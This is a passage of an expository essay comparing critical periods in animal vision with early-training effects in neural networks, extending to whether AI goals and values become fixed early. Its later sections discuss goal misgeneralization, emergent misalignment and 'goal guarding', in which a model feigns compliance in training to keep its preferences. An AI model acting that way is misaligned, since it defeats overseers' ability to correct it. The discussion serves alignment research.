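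"Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks" also compares where the changes occur. Visual deprivation in animals mostly alters the primary visual cortex and has little effect on the retina or on higher visual areas. In the network, blur left the middle layers underdeveloped and the distribution of Fisher information in the lowest layers almost unchanged. However, the top layers gained a good deal of Fisher information, unlike the higher visual areas, which change little. The deficit also affected the lowest layers, since the filters in the first layer became smooth.

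Achille and colleagues suggest that brains may prune connections because they have already lost information plasticity, rather than losing it because of the pruning. Biologists could test this, but the network results provide no direct evidence for it.

### Competition between the eyes

The parallel is closer for competition between inputs, because researchers measured similar things in animals and networks. After an early squint, most cortical cells respond to only one eye, much as a network's final units came to favor one side's input after early training on unrelated half-pictures. However, *Otx2-PNN Interaction to Regulate Cortical Plasticity* describes the eyes' signals as competing where they first meet in the cortex, whereas the network's one-sided units were just before its output.

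Guillery tested for competition in 1972 by closing one eye of kittens and destroying a small patch of the retina in the open eye. Closing an eye normally stunts the cells that relay its signals to the cortex, but here it spared the cells for the part of the view that the open eye could no longer see. Disuse cannot explain the difference, since the closed eye was equally deprived everywhere, and these cells were spared because they had no competition from the open eye.

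Kleinman and colleagues reproduced this pattern in their linear network. The blocked pathway later learned only the feature that the other pathway could not represent. Their lesion removed one pattern of inputs and outputs rather than a patch of the visual field, but the logic is the same.

However, the linear model does not match older kittens. In the depth-3 example, the blocked pathway ended slightly stronger than it started, so it would learn the feature about as fast as a new pathway if the dominant one disappeared. Similarly, closing a kitten's good eye at five weeks lets the deprived eye regain its connections, but closing it at fourteen weeks does not. Competition can therefore explain why the deprived eye loses its connections, but not why it later becomes unable to regain them.

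### What closes a critical period in animals

That later resistance seems to come from changes in the brain's plasticity. Research by Takao Hensch and others traced the opening of the critical period to inhibitory nerve cells, which quiet other cells by releasing a chemical called GABA. In mice, the critical period for eye closure runs from about day 20 to day 32 after birth. *Mouse vision as a gateway for understanding how experience shapes neural circuits* describes experiments in which increasing inhibition made the period start early. Deleting an enzyme needed to make GABA prevented it from starting.

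Inhibition may also end the period, but this is less certain. A 2026 review, *Molecular and Cellular Mechanisms of Synaptogenesis and Synaptic Refinement During Cerebellar Circuit*, lists the maturation of inhibitory circuits among the causes of closure. *The Role of GABAergic Inhibition in Ocular Dominance Plasticity* describes the evidence for this as much weaker than the evidence that inhibition opens the period, and points to other mechanisms.

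Several of these mechanisms limit plasticity. One is the perineuronal net, a mesh of proteins and sugars that forms around certain nerve cells as the critical period ends. Carulli and Verhaagen (2021), in *An Extracellular Perspective on CNS Maturation*, report that disrupting these nets in adult animals restores critical-period plasticity. For example, *From Resilience to Vulnerability* describes an experiment on adult rats in which an enzyme that breaks down the nets reopened the critical period for the balance between the eyes.

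Another brake is the receptor for Nogo, a protein found in the insulation around nerve fibers. The receptor limits the growth of new connections, and animals without it stay plastic into adulthood. A further brake, the protein Lynx1, affects the balance between excitation and inhibition. *Regulating Critical Period Plasticity* reports that when such brakes are lifted, closing one eye can again change an adult's cortex. Researchers hope to use this to treat neurological disorders, although *Shifting Developmental Trajectories During Critical Periods of Brain Formation* warns that reopening a critical period also makes the brain vulnerable.

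An ordinary network has no equivalent of the biological brakes that limit later changes in an animal's brain. The nearest thing is a falling learning rate, which limits later changes on a fixed timetable, regardless of what the network has learned. Resetting the rate, as Pawlak did, resembles removing a brake. But a learning-rate schedule usually slows all the weights together, whereas biological brakes act on particular cells and connections. The rate also usually starts high or rises within the first few epochs, while an animal's critical period doesn't begin until inhibition matures.

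### Two conclusions about brains

The network experiments might show that critical periods in animals result from the dynamics of learning rather than from biochemical changes or, more weakly, that learning dynamics alone can produce similar effects. Kleinman and colleagues come close to the stronger conclusion when they offer their model as an alternative to the biochemical explanation. Achille and colleagues are more cautious, saying that networks need not be valid models of the brain, but they suggest that biological mechanisms may have evolved in response to constraints that apply to any learning system.

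The evidence suggests that critical periods can arise without biochemistry, but not that biochemistry plays no part in animals. Networks have no biochemistry, yet early deficits can have lasting effects on them, in some cases even at a constant learning rate. In mice, however, biologists can start a critical period early by increasing inhibition, or reopen one in adulthood by removing a factor that limits plasticity. If the progress of learning alone controlled the timing, these interventions should not work.

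Learning dynamics may still contribute to critical periods in animals. Dark-rearing shows that experience affects the timing of these periods. Lee and colleagues also point to "sleeper effects", deficits from early deprivation that appear only much later in life. They argue that a permanent change in the rules of learning explains these effects poorly, and that early disruption may instead lead the brain to a different solution under the same rules. Researchers could test whether learning dynamics contribute by removing the brakes on plasticity in adult animals with different early experience, and measuring whether that experience still limits what they can learn.

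### Why newborns' blurred vision may not be harmful

Newborns have eyesight of roughly 20/400 or worse, so they have to be within about 20 feet of something that an adult can make out at 400. If early blur did lasting harm to people, as it does to some networks, normal development would be harmful. Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity* that the blur is useful.

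Children treated for cataracts present from birth later have trouble judging how the features of a face are arranged. The usual explanation is that they missed a critical period for learning faces. The 2018 paper suggests instead that their vision was too sharp when they began to see, so they skipped a blurred stage in which the brain learns to combine information over large areas. As evidence, its network trained on blurred images first tolerated more blur and had units that responded to larger areas of the picture.

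Katzhendler and Weinshall repeated the experiment with 250 epochs of blurred faces followed by 250 of sharp ones. The resulting network was more accurate than one trained only on sharp faces, but only on blurred test pictures, and it was less accurate on sharp ones. Because blur was partly meant to represent distance, they also tested the networks on shrunken faces, and the network trained only on sharp faces did better at every size. Its features were also more useful for recognizing new faces and indoor scenes, even though its units responded to smaller areas of the image.

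The benefit for blurred pictures does not extend to most objects. Jang and Tong (2021), in *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence of blurry to clear*, trained AlexNet, an early image network, on either the faces of 395 celebrities or 1,000 classes of objects. They reduced the blur in stages and kept the learning rate at 0.01. The face network stayed good at recognizing blurred faces. The object network correctly classified 19.2% of strongly blurred pictures after the first stage, but only 0.4% after the second, which used half as much blur. By the end it performed much like a network trained only on sharp pictures, so the early blur had little lasting effect.

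Jang and Tong attribute the difference to how much each network still had to learn. The face network had almost perfect training accuracy by the second stage, so there was little error left to change its features. The object network could still improve by using fine detail, and learning to do so overwrote what it had learned from blurred pictures. Even with gradual sharpening, networks trained only on dog breeds or bird species were less accurate on sharp pictures if they had started with blurred ones.

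Lowering the learning rate might preserve a network's early features, much as closing a critical period could preserve what an infant has learned. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and Sinha (2025), in *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development*, tested this by training AlexNet for 50 epochs on blurred images and then 50 on sharp ones. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth or a hundredth at the switch helped mainly with blurred images, by at most six percentage points, and the gain was smaller in a ResNet. Networks that saw the sharp images first also improved slightly on blurred ones, so part of the benefit probably came from better optimization in general.

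In the same experiments, early layers also settled before later ones, even at a constant learning rate, much as basic visual abilities become fixed at a younger age than more complex ones. This supports the weaker conclusion, since the network had no built-in schedule that made its layers settle in that order.

The benefit that Raj and colleagues reported in December 2025 extended to objects, but they kept some blurred pictures in training to the end. On CIFAR-10, they used only strong blur for 13 epochs and added weaker blur for the next 27. They also tested an All-CNN, the type of network used in the original blur experiment. Its error rose from 6.1% to 6.8% on sharp pictures and fell from 31.2% to 27.8% on corrupted ones. Stronger initial blur did more harm. For a ResNet-18 on larger photographs, making the blur filter four times as wide raised the error on sharp pictures from 14.2% to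 17.5%.

The experiments differ in several ways at once. The last column compares each result with training only on sharp pictures:

| Experiment | Epochs before mostly sharp pictures | How the blur ends | Learning rate at that point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achille and colleagues, objects | 140 of 300 | Abruptly | 0.0007 | Much worse on sharp pictures |
| Katzhendler and Weinshall, faces | 250 of 500 | Abruptly | 0.001 | Worse on sharp pictures, better on blurred ones |
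| Jang and Tong, faces | 400 of 500 | In stages | 0.01 | Much better on blurred pictures |
| Jang and Tong, objects | 40 of 50 | In stages | 0.01 | Little difference |
| Raj and colleagues, objects | 40 of 200 | In stages, with some blur kept | Not given | Slightly worse on sharp pictures, better on corrupted ones |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Features that remain coarse after early blur can lower accuracy on sharp pictures and raise it on blurred ones, so the same lasting effect can count as harm or benefit. The length of the blur also matters. The blur-only phase in the 2025 CIFAR-10 experiment ended at epoch 40, about when serious harm began in the original experiment. When the sharp pictures were introduced, Jang and Tong's networks also had a learning rate about 14 times that of the original network after 140 epochs of blur.

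The effect of ending the blur gradually is less clear. A gradual end made little difference in the 2025 AlexNet experiments. Raj and colleagues found a large error when the blur ended abruptly, but that version also left out the blurred pictures later in training.

These results do not show that newborns need blurred vision. Adults still see blur in peripheral vision and whenever something is out of focus, so their experience resembles training on a mixture of blurred and sharp images. Networks trained on such a mixture gained most of the robustness without a blur-only phase. The US National Eye Institute, which funded the 2018 study, suggested that children might benefit if their eyesight improved more gradually after cataract surgery. The network results are too inconsistent to guide treatment, and testing the idea would require evidence from these children.

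## Whether goals and values have a critical period

Early blur can leave a network worse at recognizing ships, but recognizing ships is an ability. It is a separate question whether early training can also fix what a network comes to pursue. Early training might have a lasting effect on at least four things:

- **Features** are what a network computes from its input, such as edges or speech sounds.
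- **Skills** are what it can do with those features, such as naming an object or finding a way through a maze.
- **Dispositions** are stable tendencies to behave in a certain way, such as refusing dangerous requests.
- **Goals** are outcomes that a system's behavior tends to bring about across many situations, including unfamiliar ones. Its values are the priorities it gives to goals that conflict.

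A disposition may or may not reflect a goal. A chatbot that won't explain how to pick a lock might be trying to prevent burglary, or it might refuse any question that contains the word "lock".

Almost all of the evidence so far concerns features and skills, such as the smooth first-layer filters left by training on blurred images and the traces of a forgotten language in a speech network's lower layers, so it doesn't settle whether goals have a critical period. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that earned reward for visiting spheres in the correct order. During training it could do this by following an expert, and it learned to follow. When paired with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it still followed and lost a lot of reward, although its training had never rewarded the wrong order.

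A second agent could instead learn the order itself. It could see and move as well as the first agent and earn the same reward in training, but pursue a different goal. Only a test with an unreliable partner would tell the two apart. Early training could therefore change either an agent's goal or its features without affecting the other. With blurred vision, for example, the second agent would still aim for the right order but follow it badly. Test accuracy, the usual measure in the deficit experiments, cannot distinguish a changed goal from damaged features.

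### Why early goals might last

The main argument for a critical period comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent chooses actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The agent's choices determine its training data, so an agent that already pursues one goal rarely tries alternatives and rarely produces data on whether they would be rewarded.

A small example shows how far this argument goes. Suppose an agent chooses between objects A and B, and picks A with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$. If the rewards are $r_A$ and $r_B$, gradient updates change $\theta$ on average at the rate

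$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = p(1-p)\,(r_A - r_B)$$

Early training has rewarded only A and raised $p$ to 0.99. If later training rewards both objects equally, the right-hand side is zero, so the preference for A lasts indefinitely. If later training rewards only B, the preference reverses, but at first it changes about 25 times more slowly than it would from even odds, because $p(1-p)$ is 0.0099 instead of 0.25. Returning to even odds takes exactly as long as it took to get from even odds to 0.99. The loop therefore makes a goal persistent, but it gives early training no advantage over an equal amount of later training that contradicts it.

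Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's "shard theory" of human values builds on a similar loop. It describes values as influences on decisions, called shards, that form through reward and become active in particular situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile is rewarding, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. According to LessWrong's page on *shard theory*, reward strengthens the circuits behind a shard, making the shard more likely to trigger in similar situations. An early shard would then have more chances to lead to reward than a competing shard that formed later.

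Critics have mostly attacked the theory as an account of people. They cite twin studies in which genetic differences explain a good part of the variation in adult values and family environment explains much less. Defenders reply that genes may act partly by influencing people's experiences, and that studies within one culture can't detect what the culture teaches everyone. A more important objection for networks is that the theory doesn't specify which units make up a shard or whether training can reassign them, so it can't predict when a shard becomes hard to replace. The theory also allows for later change, since its proponents use negotiation between shards to explain why people revise their values after moral reflection.

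Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger address the question more generally in their 2022 post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. They define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of its training. It could be high if features learned early remove the error that would have trained alternatives, or if there are several stable ways to organize a model's knowledge. It could be low if networks reorganize late in training, as in grokking, or if one solution is so much better that training reaches it regardless of those details.

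Hebbar and Hubinger are interested in whether developers could check a model's goals halfway through training, while the model is still simple enough to understand. If path dependence is high, the result of that check should still hold at the end of training. If more general circuits form late and replace the old ones, it may not. They say they are mostly agnostic about which is true.

Readers of the post disagreed more sharply. One was willing to bet that most current architectures have basically no path dependence, because training runs replicate so well. Another replied with a small network trained on toy data, first for 100 steps with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights and then without it. For at least 5,000 steps after the penalty was removed, the network kept the kind of decision boundary that the penalty produces. The two readers meant different things by path dependence.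 Even if runs that differ only in their random seed may all end up alike, a deliberate early intervention can still change the outcome, and this is the kind of sensitivity that matters for critical periods.

Other readers doubted that a single answer applies to all of machine learning. One of them expected the path dependence that matters for safety to come mainly from training in which a model's behavior affects its later data, as in reinforcement learning but not in ordinary language-model pretraining.

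Goals, unlike features, might also persist because the model protects them. A model that recognizes it is in training could behave as its trainers want in order to keep the preferences it already has, and training would then have nothing to correct. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) discusses this possibility under the names goal guarding and goal crystallization. It suggests that a model that starts post-training with good tendencies may be less likely to acquire and protect a bad goal, but it doesn't test this.

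### Why goals might stay easy to change

The opposite argument starts from networks' quick recovery from swapped class names, where the features stay useful and only the way the network uses them has to change. Goals might work in the same way. Suppose an agent judges each outcome $x$ by

$$V(x) = g \cdot \phi(x)$$

where $\phi(x)$ lists its features and $g$ says how much each one is worth. Exchanging two numbers in $g$ would turn an agent that seeks red objects and avoids blue ones into one that does the reverse, without any need to relearn color. If real networks store goals like this, goals should be easier to change late in training than features are.

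Late changes in disposition give this argument some support. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning well-behaved language models on narrowly unsafe data could make them broadly misaligned, meaning that they act against what their developers or users intend. They call this effect emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on text about well-behaved AI systems did not prevent it. So a short, late phase of training can change dispositions well beyond the subject it covers, even after hundreds of billions of tokens of earlier training.

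That doesn't show that fine-tuning changed a goal or removed the earlier disposition. It might only have made a different pattern of behavior more likely, one the model had already learned from its pretraining text.

### Agents that overfit their first experiences

The best-known case of lasting early influence in reinforcement learning is the primacy bias. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) define it as a tendency to overfit initial experiences that damages the rest of learning. They trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. In one version, the agent collected 100 data points and updated its network 100,000 times on only those points before resuming normal training. It never recovered, even after training on almost a million new data points. Normal training made one update per step, so the later updates outnumbered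 the early ones by nearly ten to one.

In a second experiment, Nikishin and colleagues trained an agent with nine updates per step, which made it overfit and perform poorly. They then gave all of its experience to a new agent with random weights, which quickly learned to run well. The data were good enough, but the first agent could no longer learn from them. Igl and colleagues had similarly found that a new image network learned well from a damaged network's predictions.

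The remedy was to reset some or all of the network's layers to random weights at regular intervals while keeping the stored experience. For Atari games, the researchers reset only the last of five layers. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered quickly. Resets raised the average score (over the middle half of results) by 26% on Atari games and by 31% to 34% on simulated robots. The benefit grew with the number of updates per step. Deleting the stored experience as well badly hurt performance, which suggests that recovery depended largely on keeping it.

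These results concern ability rather than goals. The reward was the same throughout, and the overfitted agent ran badly rather than running somewhere else. A low score alone can't rule out a change of goal, and the experiments included no test in which different goals would lead to different behavior. The overfitting also always came at the start of training, so the experiments don't show that the same number of repeated updates would do less harm later.

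*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 survey, reports that researchers now attribute the effect less to early overfitting and more to measurable causes, such as inactive units, growing weights and less diverse features. These are also familiar from networks trained on labeled data.

Similar findings about language models also concern ability rather than goals or values. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) finds that large models have less "primacy bias", which it defines as the extent to which early text makes a model worse at fitting later text. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) recommends adding specialized text as early in pretraining as possible, because models trained on it only in fine-tuning have to be larger to perform as well in that field.

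### One goal after another

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) comes closer to measuring goals. Its agents learned to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, in a small maze. Reaching it earned 1 point, and every other move subtracted 0.1. Twelve agents trained on one goal, and 96 trained on two in a row, for three million steps each. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs and 100 attempts per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

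The agents chose between objects fairly consistently, even though nothing in training determined how they should choose. Brown and Young gave every object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted about 90% of the preferences they had held back for testing. This makes it reasonable to describe the agents as having goals, at least in this simple world.

Early goals outlasted the training that produced them. An agent trained to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favored blue objects and diamonds. In these runs, though, the second set of mazes contained only the new goal, so an attraction to blue diamonds never hurt the agent's performance. A stricter test would include the old goal in the second set of mazes as a distraction that earns no reward.

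The experiment also separates order from quantity, because both stages were equally long. Reversing them changed the final preferences when the two goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect when they didn't. Brown and Young explain the agents' behavior with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training on a goal raises those values until their sum reaches a target. The following simplified version assumes that all values start at 0, every feature is equally easy to learn, and the target is 1:

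| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

After training on the red diamond, a red cross already has half the target value because it is red. The second stage adds only the remaining 0.5, split between red and cross, so the first shape ends up with twice the value of the second (0.5 versus 0.25). Pathways in a deep linear network compete for much the same reason. A blue diamond and a red cross share no features, so every feature ends at 0.5 in either order. The first shape's advantage also disappears if training keeps alternating between the red diamond and the red cross, since diamond and cross then both settle at a third.

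Order turned out to matter much less than which goals an agent had trained on. Brown and Young fitted several versions of their model to 298 agents, including some that had trained with distracting objects. Lower numbers mean better predictions of the agents' choices:

| Information the model uses | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| All goals, in order | 0.151 |
| All goals, ignoring order | 0.153 |
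| Last goal only | 0.204 |
| None (random guess) | 0.368 |

Including the training order helped more when the researchers fitted the model only to agents with one goal and then predicted the choices of agents with two. The error was 0.185 with the order and 0.202 without it. The researchers caution that their model may not fully capture how order works. They also trained each agent only once, with one type of network and one length of training per stage, so the results don't show whether a longer second stage would erase the first goal.

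### Text about AI, early and late

Tice and colleagues studied dispositions on a larger scale, in language models. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI systems. They removed most of this text for some models, and for others added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations. The models then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in each of 4,174 questions. One question was whether to make a successor model loyal to its developers' goals or to the model's own.

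The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions but not the second:

| Text about AI in pretraining | Situations covered | Situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
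| Extra text about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

All the models then had the same post-training. When given an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on unchanged text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the covered situations, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with extra text about well-behaved AI. The pretraining text therefore still affected behavior after post-training.

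The effect of text about misbehaving AI did not last in the same way. After post-training, the model trained on extra text of this kind was less misaligned than the one trained on unchanged text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behavior early may make that behavior easier to target in post-training. On this measure, a bad influence during pretraining did no lasting harm, unlike blur.

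Their comparison of early and late insertion gives little support to a critical period either. Some models received the synthetic documents throughout training, while others received them only in the last 9% or in a final stage of about 1%. Before post-training, documents inserted later changed the models' answers more, whether they described well-behaved or misbehaving AI. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 13.2% for the model that had seen text about well-behaved AI throughout and 15.2% for the one that had seen it only in the final stage. Text about misbehaving AI could raise misalignment after post-training when it was inserted late.

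The small advantage of starting early is hard to interpret because the models with late insertion saw only about a tenth as much synthetic text. The models that started early saw the text throughout training, so there was no equivalent of ending a deficit, which would mean removing the text partway through and continuing on ordinary data.

The questions measure which action a model predicts an AI assistant would take. They don't show whether the model would take that action in a long task, much less whether it has a goal that the action serves.

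### Order or amount

If pretraining strongly influences a model's dispositions, the reason may be that it comes first, or only that it uses so much of the data. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, about 99% of the training tokens came before post-training, so we would expect most of the model's tendencies to come from pretraining even if the order of the data made no difference.

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) took models that had been trained to be safer or more helpful and fine-tuned them further. The models' performance fell rapidly towards that of the pretrained model, then declined much more slowly. They call this tendency to revert to pretrained behavior elasticity, and found that it was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

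Their explanation treats a language model as a way of compressing its training data. When further data disturb the model, its fit to each earlier dataset gets worse in inverse proportion to the size of that dataset. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one:

$$F \propto |\mathcal{D}_i| \cdot \Delta D_i$$

Here $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$ and $\Delta D_i$ is how far the model's predictions move away from it. If the pretraining data are a thousand times as large as the data used to train good behavior, the good behavior deteriorates a thousand times as much as the model's fit to the pretraining data.

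The formula contains the sizes of the datasets but not their order. The theorem behind it assumes a model trained on all the data combined, so the result would be the same if the good behavior had come first. Reversion to pretrained behavior is therefore not evidence of a critical period, although it can look like one. Size may not be the whole explanation, however. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that the elasticity account also predicts that models trained on more examples of good behavior start out better but deteriorate faster when fine-tuned on bad ones. The inverse rule alone would suggest slower deterioration.

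### The same lessons at different times

Separating the effects of data order and data amount requires giving models the same data at different times. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) did this in part. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, starting with only harmless text. After 0%, 20% or 60% of training, they added material derived from harmful text. This material included rewritten passages that explain the danger and examples of refusing a request. A fourth model never received it.

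The best starting point depended on how the researchers generated the models' answers. With ordinary sampling, the safest models were usually those that started at 20% or 60%. After fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, which can weaken safety training, 20% was best. With a search method that discards continuations likely to be harmful, starting at 0% was usually best. An early start also made it easier to tell safe from harmful text using the model's internal features, though it did not always lead to the safest behavior.

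A model that started seeing the safety material 60% of the way through training could see it only during the remaining 40%, so timing and amount varied together. Sam and colleagues point out that more material did not consistently make models safer, so amount alone can't explain the results. But the results could still reflect both a benefit from starting later and a harm from seeing less material.

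Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) controlled the amount much more closely in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They wrote a constitution, a list of principles for an AI assistant, and had another model use it to write short first-person reflections on about 10% of the pretraining documents. One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on these reflections throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining, while another was trained on them only in the last stage. Both were trained to predict exactly the same tokens overall and had the same post-training.

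The model that had the reflections from the start did better on values than the one that got them late. It scored 14 percentage points higher on difficult questions about the constitution, and in moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training, it chose the risky option 19 points less often. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest, whereas the late model, like those without reflections, put learning and creativity first. In smaller models with less pretraining, the advantages were only 7 and 4 points. But late reflections worked as well as early ones, or better, at helping models resist attempts to trick them into answering harmful requests.

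Minder and colleagues suggest that such timing effects may resemble critical periods in vision. Their experiment is the strongest evidence for that idea, but the late reflections came during the cooldown at the end of pretraining, when developers normally lower the learning rate. The late model may have learned less from them because its steps were smaller, as happens when sharp pictures arrive late in the blur experiments. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the learning rate had gone back up before the last 9% of training, and text added late was nearly as effective as text added throughout. The studies also differ in other ways, including how closely the added text matched the test questions, so the learning rate may not explain the different results. Repeating Minder and colleagues' late version with a higher learning rate would help test whether it does.

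The early model also continued to train on reflections until the end of pretraining, so the comparison shows that a late start was worse than steady exposure, but not that the first part of training mattered most. A model trained on all of its reflections in the first half would be a better test of whether early training matters most.

The early model's behavior did not always reflect what it had learned. Its advantage in the dilemmas appeared only when post-training used answers written in the same character as the reflections. Minder and colleagues interpret this using the theory that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters and post-training selects one as the assistant. This theory could reconcile the two main arguments about goals. Switching between characters would be easy at any time, as emergent misalignment suggests, but adding one the model had not learned in pretraining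 would be hard.

Even the early model's values were not fixed. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the values of every model, although the early model's remained the strongest. Mixing in 3,000 of the earlier safety examples reversed most of this loss. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model learned compassion for animals late in pretraining. Later training in general helpfulness eroded it, but training in coding did not. How long a value lasts seems to depend on both when the model learned it and whether later training competes with it.

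No study found so far applies a full deficit protocol to goals. Brown and Young's mazes would be a suitable place to try. An experimenter could reward the wrong object from step $t$ to step $t+k$, then reward the right one with the wrong one still present, using the same learning rates and number of steps after every deficit. The counterpart of the sensitivity curve for blur would be

$$G_k(t) = P(\text{wrong object} \mid \text{deficit from } t \text{ to } t+k) \;-\; P(\text{wrong object} \mid \text{no deficit})$$

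where $P$ is how often the finished agent goes to the wrong object when it could reach either. As with blur, a fall from an early peak would indicate a critical period for the goal, provided the agents still found their way through the maze equally well.
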